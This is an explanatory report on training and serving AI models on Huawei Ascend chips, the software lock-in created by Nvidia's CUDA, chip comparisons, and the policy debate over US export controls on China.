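# Training and serving frontier AI models on Huawei Ascend chips, and what dependence on Nvidia's software means for export controls

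## CUDA, Ascend and the export controls in brief

Ascend is a family of AI chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. It is China's main alternative to the chips of Nvidia, the US company whose processors run most of the world's AI work. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese developers can buy. A developer who switches to Ascend has to change software as well as hardware, because most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its own chips, and CUDA code does not run on Ascend. Software lock-in occurs when a developer stays with one maker's chips because moving the software to another's would take too much time and money or lose too much performance. Porting means making the software run correctly on the new chip and then making it run fast. Analysts disagree about whether dependence on CUDA strengthens the US controls or whether the controls are weakening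 that dependence.

### What an AI chip does

A chip stores a large language model as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and running it consists mostly of multiplying grids of weights by grids of numbers that represent those tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, divides an AI chip into two core parts. The logic die does the arithmetic. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it consists of stacks of memory dies that hold the weights and send them to the logic die through thousands of short, densely packed wires. Arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives, can matter as much as the speed of the arithmetic. The largest models don't fit on a single chip, so the links between chips also limit performance.

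A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. (Huawei's documents usually call it an "operator".) Programmers write kernels to fit the hardware, and Nvidia's chips differ from Huawei's. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) spread work over thousands of identical small cores, according to *HyperOffload* (2026), a paper on memory management for Ascend systems. An Ascend chip has a few dozen larger AI Cores instead. Each usually combines one Cube unit, which is very fast at matrix multiplication but inflexible, with two Vector units for other work, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend. Separate engines move data between the HBM and small buffers on the chip. A matrix kernel for Ascend therefore brings a tile of each matrix into the buffers, has the Cube unit multiply them, passes the result to the Vector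 units if it needs further processing, and writes it back. Much of the skill is in keeping all these units busy at once. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has 48 AI Cores, 24 on each of the two dies in its package, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems.

### Training and serving

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from a large body of data. The chips run a batch of text forward through the model, measure the error in its predictions, work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and share the results with one another before the next step. They process many tokens at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, and sharing the results puts load on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, a scale at which chips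 spend more of their time waiting for one another.

Post-training adjusts the model's behaviour after pre-training. When developers use reinforcement learning for this, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the weights are updated to make the better answers more likely. The work alternates between generating text and training, so the hardware has to be decent at both.

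Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a multiplication or addition. TFLOPS and PFLOPS are trillions and quadrillions of FLOPs per second.

MFU = (FLOPs the model needs per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPS per chip)

As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOPs per token for every parameter in use, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Pangu Ultra MoE, a Huawei model, uses 39 billion parameters for each token, so training it takes about 234 billion FLOPs per token. If 384 Ascend 910Cs with a combined peak of 289 PFLOPS trained it at 370,000 tokens per second (an invented speed), the MFU would be 30%. Waiting does not count towards MFU, nor does arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory. A slow chip with a high MFU can still do less work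 than a fast chip with a low one.

Serving a finished model, also called inference, has two stages. The first, prefill, reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens, and speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the weights again, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far, so speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Operators reduce the repeated reads by decoding many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them, although each user's KV cache must still be read separately.

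Many of the largest models complicate this further because they are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a token passes through only a few. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Huawei engineers, reports that Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since every expert must remain available. If tokens are routed evenly, each expert processes only one in 32. The common remedy is expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many chips and pools enough requests to keep each expert busy. Tokens must then travel to the chips that hold their experts and back at each layer. Zuo and colleagues note that many operators confine this traffic to a single server because ordinary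 networks between servers cannot carry it efficiently.

Huawei works around that limit with supernodes, sold under the name SuperPoD, which join many chips through an internal network fast enough for software to treat them as one machine. CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 general-purpose processors. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one rack. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the 384-chip network lets every chip send at full speed at the same time, but the 8,192-chip design for the next generation needs layers of switches, so distant chips share routes that can become congested. The larger machine's performance therefore depends heavily on software that keeps the busiest traffic between nearby chips.

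### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia announced CUDA, a way to program its graphics chips for general computation, in 2006 and first released it publicly in 2007. It consists of an extension of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler that turns those kernels into instructions for Nvidia chips, tuned libraries for common operations, and tools for finding errors and slow code. Most AI developers seldom write CUDA themselves. They work in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA kernels, so they depend on Nvidia largely through code that other people have built up.

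CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, and Epoch AI dates its first release to 2018. Programmers write its kernels in Ascend C, a C++ programming model, and the kernels run on the chip's AI Cores, according to the *Basic Architecture* page of Huawei's developer guide. Epoch AI judges CANN far less mature than CUDA. The hardware it supports is also changing. Older Ascend chips apply one instruction to a whole block of numbers (SIMD), whereas the 950 generation adds the GPU style, in which many threads handle separate pieces of data (SIMT). It also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which suits scattered data. In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) said that the combined design would make development easier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation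 Ascend NPUs* raises the possibility that slow adoption of the new systems reflects how much software developers must redesign. Both could be true, since the new chip may be easier to program even if developers have to rewrite their existing code.

### The chips compared

Huawei's two 2026 chips use the same logic die but different memory. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. The table compares them and the 910C with three Nvidia chips. All arithmetic figures are theoretical peaks in TFLOPS. BF16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and leaves less data to move, but reduces precision.

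| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | none | 1,784 | 2,007 | none | none | 13,500 |
| FP8 | none | 919 | 1,034 | 1,979 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| BF16 | about 750 | 486 | 547 | 989 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |
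| Links, both directions | 0.78 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

Huawei sells the 950 chips in several grades, or bins, based on how many cores work, and the table uses the top bin of each. The table's figures come from Huawei's white paper as transcribed by Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, and they agree with the rounder numbers in Xu's speech (1 PFLOPS in FP8, 2 in FP4). The systems on Huawei's product pages are weaker. Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 950DTs at 114.1 PFLOPS in FP4, or about 1,780 TFLOPS per chip, and its eight-chip server works out to 1,560 per chip. Both are listed with 96 GB of memory per chip. Each chip in these systems therefore has 78% to 89% of the top bin's FP4 performance and two-thirds of its memory.

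Some of the remaining figures are firmer than others. For the 910C, *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (China Research Collective, 2026), a repost of an article credited to Huawei Cloud, gives about 289 PFLOPS in BF16 for 384 chips, which works out to the 750 TFLOPS listed per chip. Xu's "up to 300 PFLOPS" would make it about 780. The H100 figures are half the headline rates on Nvidia's data sheet, which assume sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications. The B300's FP4 rate and its memory and link bandwidths come from Epoch AI. The rest of the B300 column and the whole H200 column are the commonly quoted ratings. Some sources count link bandwidth in one direction and others in both, so Epoch AI's 0.4 TB/s for the 910C and the 784 GB/s in Tom's Hardware's table describe the same connection.

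The 950DT is slower in BF16 than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the logic from two dies of about 665 mm² to two of about 400 mm², probably to get more working dies from each wafer. The new chip supports the 8-bit and 4-bit formats and has links about two and a half times as fast, and the DT version also has more memory bandwidth. A team that trains in BF16 would have to move its code to the shorter formats to get faster arithmetic from the upgrade. Huawei has also designed its own formats, HiF8 and HiF4. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues found in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* that HiF4 avoided the accuracy collapse that 4-bit integers suffered.

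Dividing arithmetic by memory bandwidth shows why Huawei split the line in two. In FP8 a weight takes up one byte, and each token needs two operations per weight. The 950DT can do about 260 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so roughly 130 tokens must share each weight before arithmetic becomes the limit. The 950PR needs about 290. A prompt of 4,000 tokens clears either bar easily in an ordinary model. A single user's decode, at one token per reading, comes nowhere near, and leaves most of the arithmetic on either chip idle while the memory works flat out. With Pangu's routing of 8 experts in 256, the 950DT's threshold rises 32-fold, to more than 4,000 tokens in the shared batch. (This ignores the KV cache, which makes matters worse.)

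The 950PR's memory may not really be HBM. Xu called it a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic for HBM.

To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, which express each chip's rated computing power as a multiple of one H100's. On the BF16 figures above, a 910C is about 0.76 H100-equivalents and a top-bin 950DT about 0.55. Epoch AI, which uses the unit, warns that it leaves out memory, links and software, and expects Ascend chips to fall short of their H100-equivalent ratings in practice.

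Huawei has since brought its next chips forward. In September 2025 Xu promised a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. A year later the company announced two versions, the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. Tom's Hardware lists the 960DT at 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, and the 960PR at 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4, with 192 GB at 2.4 TB/s. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei has lowered the 970's FP8 target from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS and raised its FP4 target from 8 to 14.

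These are announcements, and Huawei has a mixed record of meeting them. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and a card with the chip went on sale on 20 March, but it used the lowest bin and had 112 GB of memory. Huawei announced a 950DT supernode of up to 8,192 chips, but its product page lists a maximum of 1,024.

### What the US restricts

US rules affect Chinese AI computing in four ways. Exporters need a US licence to sell China processors above set performance limits, which determines which Nvidia models a Chinese developer can lawfully buy. Limits on chip-making equipment keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, and this restricts the density of the chips that Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can produce. Controls on HBM stop Chinese chip designers from lawfully buying the advanced stacked memory that foreign firms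 such as Samsung and SK Hynix make. When a Chinese firm rents restricted chips in a data centre abroad, no chip enters China, so US rules work mainly through conditions on who may use the chips and for what purpose.

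## The main views on Ascend and the chip controls

Almost everyone who argues about these restrictions accepts that Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's and that moving code between them takes work. They disagree about what follows, and most of them have a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks China's reliance on CUDA is an American asset that the US gives up by imposing strict controls. Supporters of the controls reply that China can't make enough advanced chips, whatever software runs on them, and will pursue independence with or without the controls. Huawei and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, say their joint work has made Ascend good enough for large-scale commercial use, and some Chinese commentators already call it a full substitute. Some engineers and analysts blame Huawei's software for much of Ascend's limited use. If they are right, lock-in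 to Nvidia's software is a large part of why the controls hurt China.

### Huang and the case for selling

Huang made his argument at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His premise was that the controls can't deny China computing power. He said China has abundant energy, so it can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. He also said that 7-nanometre chips, the level SMIC has reached, are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200. Developers trained most of today's models on Hopper chips, he said.

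If that is right, the controls gain the US little, and what matters is how much they harm it. Huang thinks they harm it by driving developers away from American technology. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he calls the developers who build on Nvidia's platform the most important thing the company has. He argues that their open-source advances help everyone else who uses American technology when they build on it, but will benefit Huawei's platform if they have to work on Ascend. He has made this argument since at least October 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his warning that policies meant to harm China can harm the US more.

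The argument also applies outside China, because anyone can download and run open models, and many of the best come from Chinese developers. Huang told Patel that the day DeepSeek releases a model on Huawei chips first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He reasons that developers optimise a model for particular hardware, and it then runs worse on other hardware. A buyer in the Middle East who wants to run a free Chinese model without modifying it would therefore have a reason to buy the chips that suit it. Huang fears that open models will run only on a foreign "tech stack" (the layers of hardware and software beneath a model) and that the American stack will run only closed ones.

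In his opening statement to House committees on 1 December 2026, published in full in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, Huang also said that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". On this reasoning, each order that Nvidia can't fill becomes revenue that Huawei can spend on CANN and its next chip. Huang compared the danger to 5G telecommunications, where he thinks the US mistakenly ceded leadership to China. In May he told Fox Business that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". He also argues that American control of the standard would help Washington decide who gets the most advanced technology.

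Huang's statement accepts that "national security must set the boundaries" and that America should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, similarly wanted Nvidia to be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest generation of chips, according to Leighton Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, an essay hostile to both men. Worry about Huawei also contributed to the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200. Some analysts who don't sell chips accept Huang's premise about the effect of the controls. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that the controls "are forcing China to build an alternative stack", according to *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Business Times.

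Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in selling to China. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). The US government has a financial interest too, since under the H200 decision 25% of the proceeds were to go to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia has wavered on sales. Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later, and in between the company announced that it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

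### The case for controls

Chris McGuire made the most detailed case against Huang's position after the H200 decision of 8 December 2025, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He bases his argument on manufacturing and says little about CUDA. He multiplies the computing power of each chip by the number made, then compares Nvidia's and Huawei's totals for a year.

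Huawei does badly on both counts. McGuire estimates that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He then makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimates he cites for finished chips), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

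Most of that gap comes from the lower performance of each Huawei chip. McGuire assumes that Nvidia will make about 10 million chips in 2027, so Huawei's four million would be two-fifths as many. Each Huawei chip would also have roughly one-twentieth the performance, which he attributes to SMIC being stuck at 7 nanometres without the equipment to go further. On these figures, Huang's remedy of running more chips would require roughly 200 million Huawei chips in 2027 to match the computing power of Nvidia's output that year.

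McGuire therefore reads Huawei's progress the opposite way from Huang, as "evidence that the controls are working". He thinks the drop in arithmetic speed from the 910C to the 950 chips may be a sign that SMIC is struggling. He also calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than its own factories could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. He argues that this computing power would help Chinese labs close the gap with American ones, even if the sales also kept Chinese developers using CUDA.

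Other supporters of the controls doubt that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Mike Kuiken is vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times in November 2026, he said that the Chinese intend to steal the technology, build it, or both. "They cannot, in their view, be dependent on the democratic world's technologies," he said. If he is right, the sales would give China computing power without creating lasting dependence. That month, the commission recommended that the US block any chip export to China that would divert manufacturing or AI capacity from American use.

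Kuiken's claim is in slight tension with one of McGuire's. McGuire thinks China's refusal to import some Nvidia chips, such as the weaker H20, was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones, which implies that Beijing still wanted American hardware. Both claims can be true if China wants Nvidia's chips now and independence later. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, goes further than either. He wrote in January 2026 that sales would boost China's own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang predicts nearly the opposite.

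The Trump administration isn't united on the controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June 2026 that controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. His position is compatible with selling some finished chips, but he shares McGuire's view of where China is weakest. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Warren, its senior Democrat, both want to stop advanced chips from reaching China.

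These people also have interests, though mostly of a different kind. McGuire was a deputy senior director on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, so he is defending a policy that the administration he served in built up. Kuiken's commission exists to look for security risks in trade with China. Anthropic has a commercial stake, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips itself. Huang made a similar point when he asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose an entire market to benefit another.

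### Huawei, DeepSeek and the case for Ascend

Huawei and DeepSeek claim that a chip designer and a model developer can get more out of both the chip and the model by working together, not that an Ascend chip beats an Nvidia chip. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said for the first time that it had optimised a new model to run on Huawei's chips. Huawei spoke of "close collaboration of chip and model technologies from both parties".

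The collaboration goes both ways. DeepSeek fits its models and kernels to the hardware, and its technical papers list changes chipmakers could make to run its models faster. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this to the New York Times as DeepSeek "calling out into the void to Huawei and other companies". Huawei can then adapt its next chip accordingly. The Times also reported that companies such as Huawei are betting that chips, models and applications built to work together could be good enough for most real uses, even if American companies keep the most computing power.

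On 1 December 2026, the day Huang was questioned behind closed doors in the House, DeepSeek released DeepInfer as open-source software. DeepInfer is an inference framework, the program that schedules users' requests and runs the model across many chips. DeepSeek said that DeepInfer already serves its V4.1-Flash model to the public on Ascend 950 chips, and claimed first-tier global performance in response speed and cost. It added that its own operations had confirmed that Ascend can serve models to the highest standards. DeepInfer also runs on recent Nvidia GPUs, so DeepSeek hasn't tied itself to Huawei.

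Liu Dingding, a Chinese industry analyst, told the Global Times that small and medium-sized teams could now build on DeepSeek's tested code instead of starting their low-level tuning from scratch. He thought this would greatly cut the cost of adapting models to Ascend, and he called domestic substitution "fully viable". Huang Haifeng, another Chinese commentator, described a loop of Chinese models, Chinese chips and real user traffic that takes the ecosystem "from viable to vibrant". Both describe how CUDA's advantage could shrink. One well-funded developer pays for the hard porting work and publishes it, the next team spends less, and each new user gives Huawei more reason to fix the remaining problems.

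Huawei has made more modest claims than its admirers. The New York Times reported that the company planned to release a training chip in 2026 but said it would take another year for its products to match what Nvidia was then selling.

Everyone making this case gains if buyers believe it. Huawei sells the chips, and the *Global Times* is state-owned. DeepSeek has limited access to Nvidia's chips and operates under a government that has directed technology companies to buy Chinese ones. The day after the DeepInfer release, shares of several companies linked to Huawei's computing business rose by the maximum the exchange allows in a day.

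### The software sceptics

Some of the harshest judgements of Ascend come from people who have had to use it. Mary Clare McMahon's 2025 article *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* collects their complaints. A Huawei researcher told the Financial Times that CANN made the chips "difficult and unstable to use". An intern whose company could spare only Ascend 910Bs for its interns wrote in February 2025 that working with them was "a road full of pitfalls". He could seldom find solutions to bugs online, and some problems needed Huawei's own maintenance engineers. One reader guessed that CANN would not be mature until 2027.

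McMahon says CUDA is hard to leave because of everything around it. A developer who switches has to port the code and also do without a large community that has already met most of the same errors. Huawei has responded by sending engineers to help customers, much as Nvidia did when CUDA was new. The Financial Times reported that Huawei had placed teams at Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their training code to CANN. That can work for a few large firms, but it's an expensive way to win over everyone else.

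Veronika Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, hold this view and part of McGuire's. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, they called inadequate manufacturing "probably the most important reason" for the continued dominance of Western chips in China. They put the software ecosystem second, describing it as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". They looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. They also reported that many Chinese teams served models on Ascend and saved their Nvidia chips for large training runs. They expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, though they thought training on Chinese chips was possible at a higher cost.

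These articles imply, without quite stating it, that lock-in to Nvidia's software adds to the force of the controls, on top of the shortage of chips. A ban on Nvidia chips hurts a Chinese developer only to the extent that the alternative is worse, and poor software makes every Ascend chip worse than its specifications suggest. McMahon didn't expect this to last indefinitely. She noted that the complaints developers post online can become the troubleshooting archive that CANN lacks, and that what began as necessity may "harden into habit". Huang fears much the same thing, and the two differ mostly on timing. McMahon described a slow shift and pointed out that Nvidia had needed 18 years to build the CUDA ecosystem of 2025.

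Commercial interest is harder to find in this group. McMahon wrote for *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, after a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and earlier work in the national security section of a US attorney's office. Blablová and Rahman worked for a research organisation. Engineers who have spent years learning CUDA may be quick to find fault with its rival, but the intern said he was writing to help other Ascend developers. The age of the evidence is a bigger worry than bias, because all of it dates from 2025 or earlier, before the 950 chips and DeepSeek's releases of 2026.

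### The questions in dispute

Several people hold more than one of these views. Dan Kim, a former Commerce Department official now at the research firm TechInsights, told the New York Times that the controls had both limited China's output of advanced chips and pushed its companies to innovate. The disagreement is over five questions.

- What does porting cost, and is the cost falling? Huang says that replacing an ecosystem takes "an enormous amount of time and energy". Patel pointed out to him that Anthropic already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Liu expects shared code to make the move much cheaper, and McMahon raised the possibility that AI systems could do some of the tuning.

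- How well does Ascend serve large models? DeepSeek claims first-tier results on the 950. For the older 910C, both McGuire and McMahon cite a finding by DeepSeek's engineers that it reaches 60% of the H100's performance, but they use it differently. McMahon presents it as a figure for inference that better software might raise, while McGuire cites it in a passage about training.

- Can developers train frontier models on it? Huang thinks that 7-nanometre chips are good enough. Blablová and Rahman thought it possible but costly. DeepSeek reportedly used Nvidia chips to train V4 and has turned to Ascend for V5.

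- How many chips can Huawei make? Asked by Patel how many Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered "Millions", without saying which chips he was counting. McGuire's most generous assumption for 2025 was 800,000. The Wall Street Journal put planned production of Huawei's latest chip at around 750,000 for 2026, far short of demand.

- Would selling Nvidia chips keep China dependent on them? Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in, and Chinese rivals flourished anyway. Huang replied that chips aren't like cars, and cited the staying power of x86 and Arm, the two dominant designs for general-purpose processors. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks that tighter controls could push Chinese companies to take chip development more seriously, but that it "is going to take a while". Huang's position also requires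 Chinese developers to go on choosing Nvidia when they have an alternative, and he told Fox Business in May that they "don't need ours". Kuiken's requires Beijing to keep paying for a rival to CUDA even when the original is for sale.

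## What ties AI developers to Nvidia's software

The difficulty of switching from Nvidia depends on how much of a developer's software runs only on Nvidia's chips. The top layer of the software, the Python code that describes a model, contains almost nothing specific to one chip. The bottom layer consists of kernels, which are so closely fitted to Nvidia's hardware that programmers usually have to rewrite them for any other chip.

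### From PyTorch down to the kernels

A developer building a model in PyTorch writes it as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. This code can run on another chip almost unchanged if the chip's maker supplies a version of every operation. But PyTorch's developers test and tune new features on CUDA first, McMahon explains, and the standard installation sets PyTorch up for Nvidia GPUs. Ascend support comes from torch_npu, a plug-in outside PyTorch's main code. PyTorch's automatic tests don't cover the plug-in, so a change to the main code can break it without warning. Third-party add-ons, many of which contain their own CUDA kernels, may not work with torch_npu at all.

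A trained model's weights are just numbers, so they carry over completely to another chip. A file format called ONNX stores the model's operations alongside its weights, so a team can train on Nvidia chips, export the model and run it on Ascend. But some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly, and an unusual operation still needs a kernel for the new chip. Exporting a finished model also doesn't move the training software, which has to calculate weight changes, save progress and recover when chips fail. This is one reason developers find serving easier to move than training.

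On Nvidia chips, PyTorch calls Nvidia's own libraries, such as cuDNN, which contains ready-made kernels for common deep-learning operations and runs only on Nvidia chips. A program that uses those kernels through PyTorch can switch to another chipmaker's library with little change, but the new library may lack an operation or run it slowly. Nvidia's engineers have spent years finding fast kernels for different sizes and shapes of matrix, and a rival has to repeat that work for its own chip.

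Communication software moves data between chips, and its basic operations are much the same on every maker's chips. In an all-reduce, for example, every chip ends up with the sum of all the chips' results. Code that requests an all-reduce therefore carries over from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, but the way work is divided among the chips often has to change because it depends on the network. According to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, engineers improved the serving of one model on Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks in May 2026 by spreading its experts over 16 chips instead of 8 and giving more chips to prefill. A team moving to a 384-chip Huawei supernode would have to search for the best arrangement again.

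Much of an inference framework, or engine, depends little on the chip. A chip maker that adapts vLLM or SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, can keep the code that schedules requests and supply only the parts that interact with the hardware. A Huawei engineer quoted in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) says Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM.

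Hand-written kernels are the hardest part to move to another chip. Leading laboratories write their own when no library kernel is fast enough for their models. DeepSeek, for example, has written FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for sending tokens between experts. The mathematics carries over to a new chip, but the code depends on the chip's buffer sizes, the number formats it supports and the timing of its data transfers.

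Languages such as Triton and TileLang can reduce developers' dependence on Nvidia's software. The programmer describes the work to be done on a block of data, and a compiler turns that description into code for a particular chip. Someone still has to build a compiler for each kind of chip and retune the kernels. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its own libraries on 30 September 2026.

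### Code that runs but gives wrong answers

Ported code has to run without crashing, give the right results, and be fast enough to be worth using. It can pass one of these tests and fail the next, as engineers found on several kinds of chip after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026.

The clearest case of incorrect output came from Nvidia's own software. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, didn't support V4 Pro, the larger version of the model, at release. Shan and colleagues traced the problem to a kernel built for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as the smaller V4 Flash does. V4 Pro uses 7,168. At first, a check in the code stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers then removed the check without changing the kernel. For more than a week, the engine ran V4 Pro on its default settings without crashing immediately, but it corrupted the model's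 internal data and produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix itself.

Anyone who read the output closely could have spotted that bug, but smaller errors are harder to find. Two chips can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, both acceptable, so an engineer comparing a new kernel with the original has to decide whether a discrepancy comes from rounding or a fault. In training, a small fault can build up over thousands of steps before anyone notices.

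Some of the software that keeps developers on Nvidia chips doesn't belong to Nvidia. On the day V4 was released, vLLM and SGLang ran it on most Nvidia chips without major trouble, while Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, failed. vLLM and SGLang are open projects with many outside contributors, and other chip makers are free to adapt their code.

### AMD's first month with DeepSeek V4

AMD is a useful comparison for Huawei because export controls can't explain AMD's difficulties. It is an American company, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its AI chips, and any US developer can buy them. Its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is ROCm.

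DeepSeek's V4 Pro ran on AMD's MI355X on release day, but each user received only 1 to 2 tokens per second, far below reading speed. Shan and colleagues could find only one working setup. It couldn't use the model's published mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, so it ran everything in 8 bits and had to fetch more data for each token. Many operations also had no AMD kernel, so the software fell back on generic PyTorch code, which typically breaks an operation into many small steps and writes the intermediate results to memory after each step.

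By day 26 AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than 100-fold, almost entirely by replacing those fallbacks with proper kernels. The first round of fixes brought the largest percentage gain. A few days later they got the model's experts running in 4 bits, which roughly halved the data the chip had to read for them, and moved attention from PyTorch to TileLang kernels. Next they added kernels for the scheme that every layer of V4 uses to pass data along, and the MI355X beat Nvidia's older H200 at some settings for the first time. On 19 May they removed the remaining fallbacks and fused several small operations into larger ones.

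The improvement was a hundredfold in large part because performance started out so poor. Still, the chip didn't change, so all of the improvement came from software. A buyer would have underrated the MI355X by a factor of 100 if they had judged it by its release-day performance, but relying on its specifications would have meant buying a chip that was useless for V4 Pro that week.

AMD's month is probably close to a best case. Its team knew the hardware well and concentrated on serving one famous model, with public code to work from. But Nvidia's performance was improving too. Its B300 tripled its throughput in less than a week on one engine, and its B200 produced about 1.7 times as many tokens per megawatt by early June as it had at release. In June AMD still couldn't divide the work of serving V4 Pro among several servers. That technique had been available on Nvidia's GB200 racks almost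 from the first day, and in SemiAnalysis's tests it gave up to five times the performance of a B200 setup.

### Why new models usually work on Nvidia first

Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to a feedback loop. Leading laboratories push their hardware to its limits and expose bottlenecks in kernels, compilers, memory management and communication. Nvidia removes those bottlenecks in software and accounts for them when designing its next chips. This gives the laboratories good reason to develop their next models on Nvidia chips too, and new operations in those models get CUDA kernels before they get kernels for any other platform.

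V4's first weeks fit this account. Nvidia's engineers worked on release-day support, and Nvidia structured SGLang's optimisation plan around a block-by-block diagram of the model. In June, vLLM's list of remaining work for V4 still included AMD support. A rival that begins serious work only after a model comes out starts late every time, and finishing one port doesn't supply the kernels for any new operations in the next model. This keeps developers tied to Nvidia even if CUDA is no better as a programming language.

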